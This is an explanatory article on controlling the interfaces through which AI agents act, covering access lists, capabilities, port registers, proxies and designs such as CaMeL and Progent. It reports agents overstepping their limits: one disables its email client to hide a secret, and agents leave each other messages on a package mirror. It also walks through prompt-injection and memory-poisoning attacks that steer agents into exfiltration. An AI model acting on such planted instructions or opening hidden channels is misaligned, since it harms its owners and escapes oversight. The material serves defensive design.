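# Port-based access control for AI agents: listing an agent's interfaces and controlling, monitoring and undoing what passes through them

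## What a port is, and the security ideas behind controlling it

Port-based access control limits what an AI agent can do by controlling the interfaces, or "ports", through which it acts. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it take actions, such as running commands or sending email, over many steps and with little supervision. The model itself only produces text, so it can change things in the world only through an interface such as a file system, a network connection, a payment service, or a message to a person or another agent. Port-based access control starts with a list of these ports. Each port then gets a rule on what may pass, a record of what did pass and, where possible, a way to undo the result. The method does not depend on the model behaving well, and most of its ideas are decades older than language models.

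For example, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents, each running on its own virtual machine. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. The agents had an unrestricted shell (a program that runs typed commands), in some cases with administrator rights, as well as a browser tool, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service where their owners, other people and other agents could reach them. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave and often succeeded.

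Despite that freedom, there are few ways out of the virtual machine. A shell command can change files or open a network connection. The browser can read pages and submit forms. Email and Discord carry messages to people and to other agents. If one of these agents harmed somebody's finances, data or reputation, it did so through one of those interfaces. The exception is a covert channel, in which a program signals through something never meant to carry messages, such as the timing of its work. In the other direction, a stranger could affect an agent only by putting text where the agent would read it.

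The choice of interfaces also affects the damage an agent can do. One agent in the study was under pressure to protect a secret in its email. It had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its email client altogether, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

### Fields, systems and other agents

A port is any interface through which an agent can cause an effect or take in content from outside. An effect is a change that becomes visible outside the agent's temporary workspace. For example, writing a draft in a scratch directory has no effect in this sense until the draft reaches a colleague's inbox. An interface that the agent only reads from is also a port, because what an agent reads can change what it does next.

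Some ports lead to a field, a working label for a shared medium that many parties read or write, such as a file store, a package cache, a memory store or a public website. What an agent leaves in a field can stay there for weeks and then reach someone the agent never addressed. Other ports lead to a system, a single piece of software or equipment with a defined interface, such as a payment service or a database. A system accepts only certain kinds of request, so a rule can refer to parts of a request, such as the amount and payee of a payment. A port can also lead to another agent, which receives messages in ordinary language and may act on them with permissions the sender lacks.

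One interface can lead to all of these. The shell in the laboratory did, which makes it hard to write a rule for that port. A port can also lead back to the agent that uses it. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions in files that the framework loads into the model at every turn. The agents in the study could edit those files, so text an agent wrote in one turn could return as an instruction in a later one.

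"Port" is not a standard term in this sense. Papers on agent security speak of channels, tools, sinks, effect classes or affordances, often for overlapping things. The word has two related technical meanings. In IEEE's *802.1X*, the standard for port-based access control on local networks, a machine can communicate through a controlled port only after it and its peer have authenticated each other through a separate, uncontrolled port. *Mach* (1986), by Accetta, Baron and colleagues, describes the Mach operating system, in which a port is a message queue protected by the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A program can use a port only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token of the right to send or receive.

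Mach comes closer to what agents need. GNU, whose Hurd operating system uses Mach ports, distinguishes the rights to receive, to send and to send once. A send-once right is a very narrow permission because it lets its holder put only one message in the queue.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

Two principles that recur throughout agent security come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage when a program goes wrong, for whatever reason. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, so that a program cannot bypass the limits on its permissions.

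*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described a mechanism that could do the checking. It reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel was worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write his own programs. Locks, guards and protected lines only keep outsiders away, so the panel reasoned that the defence against such a user has to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

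Its answer was the reference monitor, which compares every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device with a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A commercial system of the day showed how these requirements can fail in practice. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read from or write to a device, and most of GCOS III ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself was too large to verify as the monitor, since with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testing by attack could not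 prove the system secure either. Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the security state of the system is still unknown.

An agent closely resembles Anderson's malicious user. It has legitimate access, it writes and runs programs, and somebody other than its owner may be steering it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to the untrusted user, its tools to system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel), and the software that runs the model to the kernel.

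The comparison also carries over Anderson's assumption that every user is positively identified at all times, which agents often break. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, agents obeyed people who were not their owners and were vulnerable to others who impersonated an owner. A monitor that enforces the owner's permissions perfectly is of little help if the agent cannot tell who the owner is.

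### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

A reference monitor needs a record of who may do what. The usual picture is a matrix, with users or programs down the side and resources along the top. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small one, here with plain names for the files:

| | Password file | A personal file | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
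| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A system can store this matrix by column or by row. If it stores columns, each file has an access list of the users who may access it, and the system looks for the requester on that list. If it stores rows, each user or program has a list of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter is authorized to access the object it names.

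Miller and colleagues argue that the two arrangements behave quite differently once a system is running, although they hold the same information and people often treat them as equivalent. Under access lists, a program names a file with a string of characters that anyone can type, and the system decides separately whether the program may use it. A capability both identifies the file and grants permission to use it, so a program that cannot use a file has no way to refer to it either.

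Access lists and capabilities also differ in how finely they can divide authority. An access list needs stable names for the parties on it, so in practice it names user accounts, and every program a person runs can do everything that person can. An owner can give a capability to a single running program. Miller and colleagues describe a way for the owner to take a capability back, which critics had said was impossible. The owner hands over a forwarder, which passes requests on to the resource, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarding.

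Ambient authority is the power a program has simply because of where, or on whose behalf, it runs. Docs.rs' *ambient-authority 0.0.2*, the documentation of a small programming library, defines it as anything a program can do with the outside world that no handle represents. A handle is a reference to one particular resource. Agents tend to have a lot of ambient authority. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, when it runs on a personal computer, has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on that machine. If it runs on a separate virtual machine, the owner can grant access to one resource at a time, for example with a token that lets the agent read a calendar but not change it.

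*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates what ambient authority can lead to with a "nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory. The staff had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

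The system checked the write, and the rules allowed it. Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could not reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject the system directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to it. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

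In Hardy's view, the compiler was a deputy acting for both the user and the company. It had authority from each but could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more. With capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have held its own for the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass.

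An agent that handles its owner's mail is a deputy too. It has the owner's authority over the mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can send it instructions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends Hardy's remedy for agents, in which whatever names a resource also carries the authority to use it. This will probably help an agent less than it would have helped the compiler, whose code determined which file each kind of output went to. An agent chooses among its capabilities partly based on what it has just read, so a stranger can influence the choice without supplying a capability.

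### How an agent acts, and how text can steer it

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for people by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as a web search or a file write. In a tool call, the model outputs a tool's name and arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness, the software around the model, turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results.

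Pirch and colleagues, who call the harness the runtime, follow one request through the loop. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a call to the weather service. The harness makes the call, appends the forecast to the list of messages, and sends the whole list back to the model, which responds with a call to write the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after a maximum number of steps.

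Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place for a check. A shell complicates this because one approved call can start a program that then opens files and connections on its own.

Many harnesses add external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to a model and calling them. Each new tool can add a port. Its description also enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The description acts as an instruction there because the model has to learn from it how to use the tool.

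Prompt injection exploits this mixing by placing text in content the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. An email about a delivery might contain a line telling the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent might do it. The files that hold an agent's standing instructions often warn the model against such tricks, but Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies those warnings, so later text can override them. In port control, a constraint is a rule that something outside the model enforces.

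Agents need some of the instructions in incoming content, so stripping them all out would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where developers keep code and track problems. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Something it read has changed its task, and the user is probably pleased. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

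The paper compares the problem to the one faced by web browsers, which constantly load code from strangers. A browser usually knows the address each script came from and can confine the script accordingly. Agents have trouble telling where an instruction came from and have no equally dependable way to confine it.

### Permissions fixed in advance

The older ideas mostly assume that somebody knows beforehand what a program is for. The developer of an Android app chooses permissions from a set, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to find out whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose. It receives a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes.

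Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that rule before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. The system could wipe the agent's context and derive new permissions, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to decide what to allow next even though that context may contain text planted by a stranger.

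Fixed permissions that are broad enough for every task an agent might receive give most tasks far more authority than they need. Narrower fixed permissions will stop the agent partway through ordinary work.

The level at which a rule is written also matters. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks means little because the same click can open a menu or confirm a purchase. The messages the browser sends to the website show more clearly what the agent is doing, and ceLLMate, a research system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, enforces its rules at that level.

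Letting a model make every decision would avoid the need to write rules in advance, but Anderson wanted a monitor that could be analysed completely, and no one can do that with a language model. The same prompt can also produce different outputs. If a model refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the cases where it doesn't.

Researchers disagree about where to put the protection instead. Some would grant an agent only the permissions each task needs. Others put the check at the operating system boundary, where any program the agent starts must request files and connections. Others would monitor sequences of actions, since calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Some designs hold back an agent's effects until they pass a check, or keep the means to undo them. Some researchers also argue that permissions understate what an agent can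 bring about, because it can get people, programs and other agents to do what it has no permission to do itself.

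## How a port register is drawn up

Before using any of these designs, a team has to know which ports its agent has, so it lists them in a port register. To draw up the register, the team finds the ports, sorts them by what they lead to, and gives each a constraint, a monitoring signal and a rollback option.

### What belongs on the list

Most of what an agent does needs no entry. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give a closure rule for picking out the operations that do. An operation counts if any of these is true:

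- Its effect leaves the agent's process.
- Its effect lasts beyond the session.
- It changes something that another party will later read.

A note in long-term memory counts, even though nothing has left the machine, because it will still be there next time.

Maloyan and Namiot wrote the rule for agents that run all the time, such as OpenClaw, and they give a list of the actions it covers. A gate outside the model checks each action at one of five points:

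- **Tool calls:** calling external tools, reading the contact list, and installing, changing or running skills (saved instructions or code that extend the agent) and plugins.
- **Shell commands:** anything the agent runs on the host machine.
- **File writes:** any write outside the scratch directory, including changes to the agent's configuration and standing instructions.
- **Scheduled jobs:** creating, changing or removing them.
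- **Outbound traffic:** messages and network connections.

The gate refuses any kind of action that is not on the list, so forgetting an entry blocks a task instead of leaving a port open. A skill that makes system calls directly would bypass the gate, so Maloyan and Namiot also require a sandbox around the whole agent. They have built only part of the design, around OpenClaw's scheduler, and have not yet measured how well it works in use.

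Reading the contact list changes nothing, so the closure rule does not strictly cover it. Maloyan and Namiot include it anyway, with a default limit of ten reads in 24 hours. Stolen contacts are among the harms they consider. Most registers will probably need a few such exceptions for valuable data.

The rule tells a team whether an operation counts, but somebody still has to think of the operation. A ready-made list helps here. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sorts side effects into seven families and gives each a point of entry, a set of things to check and a bypass to close off:

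| Family | Point of entry | What the check examines | Bypass to close off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing, deleting, moving and generating files | Path, operation and resulting change | Direct file calls and helper programs |
| Shell and processes | Commands that trusted code assembles and runs in a sandbox | Command, environment, and access to files and network | Command text taken straight from untrusted content |
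| Network and services | Address, recipient and method of a request | Whose authority the request uses, and for which address | Other client programs that skip the policy |
| Repository | Patches, branches, pull requests and build workflows | Allowed paths and the exact change to the code | Applying an approved patch to a different version |
| Memory and stored state | Storing, retrieving, summarising and repairing | Where the content came from and how fresh it is | Memories with no label or an outdated one |
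| Other agents and bots | Target agent, task and permissions | Whether this agent may delegate this task | Copied text that the next agent treats as trusted |
| Packages and builds | Dependencies, workflows and install scripts | Package source and workflow privileges | Scripts that run by themselves during installation |

The last column is easy to neglect, but a rule on an email tool does little if the agent can also send mail from a script. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees hold only for side effects that go through the gate.

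The table also includes things that look like data, such as patches, database queries and build configurations. They are only text when the agent writes them, but another program will later carry them out. Santos-Grueiro treats them as effects unless a validator has limited what they can do.

### Finding the ports of a particular agent

A port register can start with the tools that the harness offers the model, but that set can change during a session. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it could call. There were 143, of which only 43 were visible at the start. The other 100 appeared after the agent used a search tool that loads more tool definitions.

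A team that buys an agent may not be able to see the harness at all, but it can question the agent. *Agent Interrogator* is an open-source Python library that does this automatically in repeated cycles. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) describes the method and a test of it. A language model asks the agent about its general capabilities, then about the specific tools behind each one. The test used three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent, with 20 runs on each:

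- The basic version had two tools. The library found each of them in 19 runs and missed both in the remaining run, which the researcher put down to a temporary error.
- Another version also had Gmail tools. The library found nine tools every time, but it found some of the later ones in only 75, 55 or 45 per cent of runs.
- The last version had no tools, and the library never reported any.

The tool with the 45 per cent detection rate replies to email, which makes it a port to other people and a serious one to miss. The researcher attributes the low rate to a limit of five cycles per run, which kept costs down but was too low for a long list of tools. Repeating the whole process also helps. If runs were independent, five of them would find this tool about 95 per cent of the time.

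The library also does not query tools that are themselves agents, a gap that more runs would not fix. If the banking agent could pass work to a second agent with its own mailbox, the results would include the second agent but not the mailbox.

Questioning an agent also depends on its tools' descriptions, which are most of what it knows about the tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent of cases. This figure is an estimate, because a language model made the comparisons.

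Many of the mismatches were overclaims, where the description includes something the code cannot do, and these hide no ports. The mismatches that matter for a register are those where a tool does more than its description states. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that also saves the city to a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A team relying on the description would list the tool as a source of inbound content and miss the stored data and the outbound connection.

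Working from a server's code is therefore safer when a team has access to it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that scans a server's code and tool descriptions for high-risk capabilities before deployment. The program can also run the server in a sandbox, and it recommends restrictive container and file-system settings.

Developers can also check an existing list against the code. Takashita did this for a trading application, declaring which parts of the program were allowed to reach which capabilities, such as placing orders. A checker then traced the function calls and failed any part that reached a capability not declared for it. The checker also would not run if the code used an undeclared destination.

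Takashita deliberately added eight holes to a copy of the application, and the checker caught all eight. The application's previous test, which searched for forbidden names, caught two. It missed, for example, an order placed through a helper function. Writing the declaration also revealed a component that, contrary to the documentation, bought shares on a practice account without approval.

The checker at first did worse on a second application, reporting three exposed functions that reached a dangerous capability when there were 11. It did not follow one type of message between parts of the program or recognise one way of naming modules. Takashita fixed both problems in an afternoon, but a team using such a checker on new software should expect others.

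A finished register can also go out of date. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way for a client to tell whether a tool has changed since somebody approved it. The suggested remedies include fixing each server at an audited version and storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved tool definition. Each row in the register should therefore record the version and hash it applies to. Even then, a server can load new code while running without changing the definition, so the team also has to watch for changes in what the tool does.

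### Why a shell is not one port

A harness may present the shell as a single tool, but the shell can replace many others. Takashita sorted the coding agent's tools into ten classes of effect. For each class, Takashita removed every tool that could produce the effect, except the shell, and asked whether the agent could still produce it.

The shell could write files, start processes, reach the network, change the repository and read secrets from the environment, which accounted for five of the ten classes. The other five, which included contacting a person and starting another agent, needed credentials that the shell did not have. This was one session, and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions, but any shell that can start other programs raises the same problem.

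A separate row for each thing the shell can reach works better than a single row labelled "shell", which would need one constraint to cover files, the network and the repository together. Each constraint works better at a point that shell commands also have to pass through. A path rule inside the file-writing tool is not enough, since a script can write to the same path, but making the directory read-only in the container blocks the script too. For a service that needs a login, the simplest constraint is to keep the credential where the shell cannot read it.

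### Sorting the ports

The rules that are possible for a port depend on what it leads to. A rule for a payment service can cap the amount. A rule for a shared folder can limit where the agent writes and how much, but it is hard to write a rule about what the text may mean to the next reader. For a port that leads to another agent, the main decision is which permissions to pass on with the task.

A register can also sort ports by effect, which saves writing a new rule for every tool. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), every tool has one of four effect labels, and the rules refer to the labels. A rule against repeating an action that creates, sends or pays then applies to both a calendar and a shop. In that study the rules are only in the model's instructions, but a register can use the same labels for constraints that the harness enforces.

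The team should also check which way data can flow through each port, because a port meant for reading may accept writes. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI left each other messages on a package mirror (an internal copy of public software packages). They used the credential they had for downloads and did not exploit a software vulnerability.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives less obvious examples. A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, may call a function that changes something. An AI system recommended rating a browser tool for finding text on a page as having no effect, but it had overlooked the tool's option to save its output to a file. Even an ordinary web request sends data out, because the address can contain whatever the agent puts in it.

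MCP servers can mark a tool as read-only, but under the protocol, clients should not trust the mark unless they trust the server. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers by how far their effects can be undone. They gave ten of the tools marked read-only the worst rating, irreversible. The ratings are drafts, and when one author reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 stayed the same. The ten read-only marks are therefore worth investigating but not proven wrong.

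### Filling in a row

For the constraint, a team can start from a checklist by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes affordances from permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world, such as a connection to a social media site. A permission is an authorisation to use it in a particular way, for example to read posts but not publish them. For each one, the checklist has the deployer consider:

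- whether the intended use requires it (if not, the agent should not have it)
- what undesirable behaviour it would make possible, given the agent's abilities
- whether the agent could manipulate users into granting more, and what would prevent this
- how far the deployer can narrow it.

Stix and colleagues apply this to an agent that manages a person's inbox. The initial proposal gives the agent access to email, the internet and the user's files, and read access to the calendar. The agent may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. They first remove internet access, since the agent can answer email without it. They then replace deletion with archiving, which also clears the inbox but still lets the user recover the messages.

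Next, they restrict the remaining ports. The agent can attach files only from one folder that the user fills, or the user approves each email before it goes out. The calendar shows the agent only whether a time is free. They block attachments or limit them to safer file types. They could also let the agent see only the current email thread, which protects the rest of the inbox but makes the agent less useful.

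The example deliberately leaves out attackers who email instructions to the agent. Against such an attacker, removing internet access helps less than it seems to, because the agent can still send information out in a reply, so the approval step matters more.

The monitoring signal needs a threshold at which somebody gets an alert, and a record that the agent cannot edit. The record should include refused requests as well as successful ones, because an agent that asks for a forbidden address several times may have a badly written constraint or may be following someone else's instructions.

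For rollback, the team enters how it can hold, reverse or compensate for an effect, or else "none". Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- There is a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender has a perfect copy of the mailbox from before.

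Restoring a snapshot can also erase later work by others. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all four variants of the test. A merge removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. A rollback entry should therefore specify what happens to work that others have done since the agent's edit.

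### An illustrative register for a coding agent

The table below describes an imaginary agent that fixes bugs in a web shop's code and sometimes rents a server for testing. The agent has a shell and works in a container, which the harness deletes after each task. All the numbers are made up, and a real team would base its own on records of ordinary use.

| Port | Leads to | Constraint | Monitoring signal | Rollback option |
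|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Field: a folder that developers also use | Writes only in the shop's code folder; container makes everything else read-only; no passwords or keys on disk | Files changed per task; alert at 200 changes or 20 deletions | Snapshot before each task, kept for 7 days; restore a file only if nobody has edited it since |
| Package mirror | Field | Downloads only, from a list of 340 packages; read-only credential that no other agent shares | Requests by type; alert at any upload attempt or 5 unknown package names in an hour | Rebuild the container without the package |
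| Outbound web requests | Field | Proxy allows 12 documentation sites; no uploads; addresses of at most 200 characters | Sites and bytes sent; alert at 3 refused requests in an hour or 100 kB sent in a day | None |
| Repository push | Field | One repository, on branches reserved for the agent; no rewriting of history; a person approves changes to build files | Pushes and scan results; alert at 10 pushes in an hour or any password or key in the code | Revert the commit; replace any key that leaked |
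| Payment service | System | One payee, the test-server company; $20 per payment and $50 per day; harness holds the credential | Daily total; alert at $30 or at 2 payments within 10 minutes | Cancel the server and claim a refund within 24 hours; no refund for hours used |
| Messages to people | People on the team | Team chat and the assigned ticket only; 10 messages per day; no attachments | Recipients and rate; alert at any other recipient or 4 messages in 10 minutes | 5-minute delay during which anyone on the team can cancel; afterwards only a correction |
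| Long-term memory | Field that leads back to the agent | 20 notes per day of at most 500 characters; harness records each note's source; no access to standing instructions | Notes written; alert at any note with a web address or command in it | 30 days of version history; delete the note and any notes based on it |
| Sub-agents | Other agents | At most 3 at once, for 30 minutes each; they cannot pay, send messages or start more agents | Number started; alert at 5 in an hour or any attempt to exceed a limit | Stop the sub-agent and discard its copy of the code; other effects follow the rows above |
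| Inbound content, through any port | The model's context | Harness labels each item with its source; no inbound text can add a payee, recipient, package or site to the lists above | Sources in context at each payment, message and push; alert if the agent requests an unlisted address that it has just read | Clear the context, restart the task and delete notes written since |

The shell has no row because all its effects pass through the interfaces already listed above. The container limits where it can write, the proxy limits its web requests, and the repository's server enforces the branch rule. Scheduled jobs have no row either, because the harness deletes the container along with anything still running in it. If the agent could schedule a job on another machine, the closure rule would require a row for that.

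Outbound web requests have "none" under rollback, so protection depends on the control and monitoring entries. A 40-character key fits easily into a 200-character address, and sending it once would trigger no alert. The key is protected because the agent can reach only 12 sites and has no keys on disk to send. The daily threshold of 100 kB is meant to catch larger leaks, and reaching it takes 500 requests at 200 bytes per address.

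Build files need a person's approval because a build server will carry out the instructions in them after the push, possibly with credentials that the agent never had. Without that approval, pushing code could open ports that are not in the register.

The limits on packages, web requests and pushes have to cover the agent and its sub-agents together. If each sub-agent had its own limits, an agent with three sub-agents could send four times as much data before anyone got an alert.

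The register needs a row for inbound content, although it is not a separate port, because it can turn a permitted action into a harmful one. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attacker who emails an agent a tip about a "daily health-check", including a web address the attacker controls. The agent summarises the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's web address. The owner did ask for a scheduled job, so checking who made the request would not reveal the attack.

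They tried the last step on a language model 20 times, giving it the stored note and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In 19 of the trials, the model scheduled the job with the attacker's address. A label on the note would have let the harness detect that the address came from a stranger's email. For the same reason, Maloyan and Namiot track other sources besides incoming messages, including files, skills, tool results, tool descriptions, the clipboard and contact list entries.

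A coding agent still has to act on bug reports and error logs, so Santos-Grueiro lets a value from such text fill one particular field after trusted code has checked it. For example, an error log can supply the path of the file that failed, but it cannot choose which tool to run or mark a change as approved. The agent can also quote the log in a ticket as evidence. If another agent later reads the ticket and can act on it, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

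## The view that each task should get only the permissions it needs

The coding agent in the illustrative register has permissions fixed in advance, so it can pay for a server and message the team even when its task is to correct a spelling mistake. Some researchers would instead grant an agent only the permissions each task needs and withdraw them when the task ends. The agent then couldn't be persuaded to misuse other permissions, because it wouldn't have them.

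Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue for this view with the example of an agent asked to summarise one email. The agent has to read text that a stranger wrote. If it can also send, forward and delete messages, the mailbox is safe only as long as the model refuses any instructions in that text. Without those tools, the model may still be deceived by the instructions but can't carry them out. Their design reveals a risky tool only once the task needs it and there is trusted evidence of authorisation, such as a recipient the user has confirmed.

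Iyer and Suresh Babu state that hiding tools does not stop an agent from using an authorised tool with the wrong arguments, and that it fails completely if text in an email can mark a recipient as confirmed. Permissions therefore have to cover arguments as well as tools, and they have to come from a source that outsiders' text cannot alter.

### Rules in the prompt and filtering at a proxy

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with filtering at a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. The experiment had 507 tools in areas such as payments, analytics and messaging. In each of 200 tasks, something in the request encouraged the agent to use a tool from an unauthorised area. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls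 and refund $5,000.

The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorised tool:

| Model | All tools visible, no rules | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Proxy hides the other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites these results but describes the range of 48.5 to 68.5 per cent as "prompt-only control". Uppala's abstract gives the same impression, but in the experiment the models in that condition had no rules. The figures for rules in a prompt are in the middle column, 4.0 to 37.0 per cent.

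The zeros follow from the design, since a model cannot choose a tool that the proxy does not offer. The proxy also checks each call as it arrives, in case the model names a hidden tool. The other two columns probably overstate how often these models would misbehave in practice, because the experiment did not let them refuse to pick a tool. All three models are also weak by current standards.

The variation between models is still a problem for anyone relying on a prompt, because the same kind of list worked nine times better on one model than on another (middle column). When a request implied the forbidden action without naming it, Qwen did worse with the list (58 per cent) than without it (52 per cent).

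Lee and Lee ran a similar comparison on data shared between companies, where a contract requires the provider to remove protected fields. When only the prompt stated this requirement, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When code enforced it on the tool's output, they reached the model in none. But the code covered only the named fields, so it let sensitive values through in all seven cases where they appeared elsewhere.

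Uppala's proxy grants tools by role, so an analytics agent always has every analytics tool. Setting narrower permissions for each task requires a source of information about that task.

### Deriving permissions from the request

The usual source is the user's request. Most designs of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. A trusted component receives the request, and sees no emails, web pages or tool results.
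2. It works out which calls the task needs and, where possible, with which arguments.
3. The agent starts work and proposes calls, perhaps under the influence of text it has read.
4. A gateway made of ordinary code compares each call with the permissions, then runs or refuses it.

Injected text can then change what the agent tries to do without changing what it may do.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the agent follow a program instead of choosing each step as it goes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

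In their example, the plan for sending Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm" has three steps: read a chat channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from it, and send the message. A malicious post in the channel cannot add a fourth step because the plan already exists. The post could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address.

CaMeL handles this with data-flow rules. Its interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data rather than grant access. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels to decide whether to allow the call.

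A policy that allows only recipients from trusted sources would stop the attack on Bob's message. It would also block the task when there is no attack, because Bob's address comes from the channel either way. To avoid this, the user would have to supply the address, or the policy would have to list the channel as a trusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, so some plans that break a policy fail before the agent has done any work.

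The split between models also roughly doubles the number of model calls, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). One suggested remedy is to handle structured content such as JSON with an ordinary parser, which also cannot follow instructions hidden in the content.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's loop unchanged and puts a policy between the agent and its tools. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule may allow the agent to search for emails from one particular sender. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the policy blocks any call that matches no rule.

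Their example shows why the user's request alone may not be enough to determine which permissions a task needs. A user tells the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" asks. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent then needs permissions for steps that the user's request didn't mention.

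In Progent, a language model proposes changes to the permission policy as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new policies. An update takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one blocked. Any other update needs approval from a person or under a rule set in advance.

Access to Slack therefore needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. If one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com, and the model that proposes updates follows it, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it. Only 6 per cent of updates in the tests needed approval. The approver has to tell Alice's list from Eve's instruction, which is difficult because both arrive as email text.

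### Fixing the arguments of a call

A permission that names only a tool leaves the agent free to choose what it does with that tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to pay $100 to BillPay through a payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount). If the permission names only send_money, an attacker can redirect the payment to Mallory without breaking any rule.

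ToolFence turns the request into a capability that fixes the tool, the recipient, the amount and the number of uses, which here is one. Ordinary code then decides on each call:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send_money(BillPay, 100) | Passes | Recipient and amount match the request |
| send_money(Mallory, 100) | Fails | The recipient does not match |
| send_money(BillPay, 100) a second time | Fails | The agent has already used its one payment |

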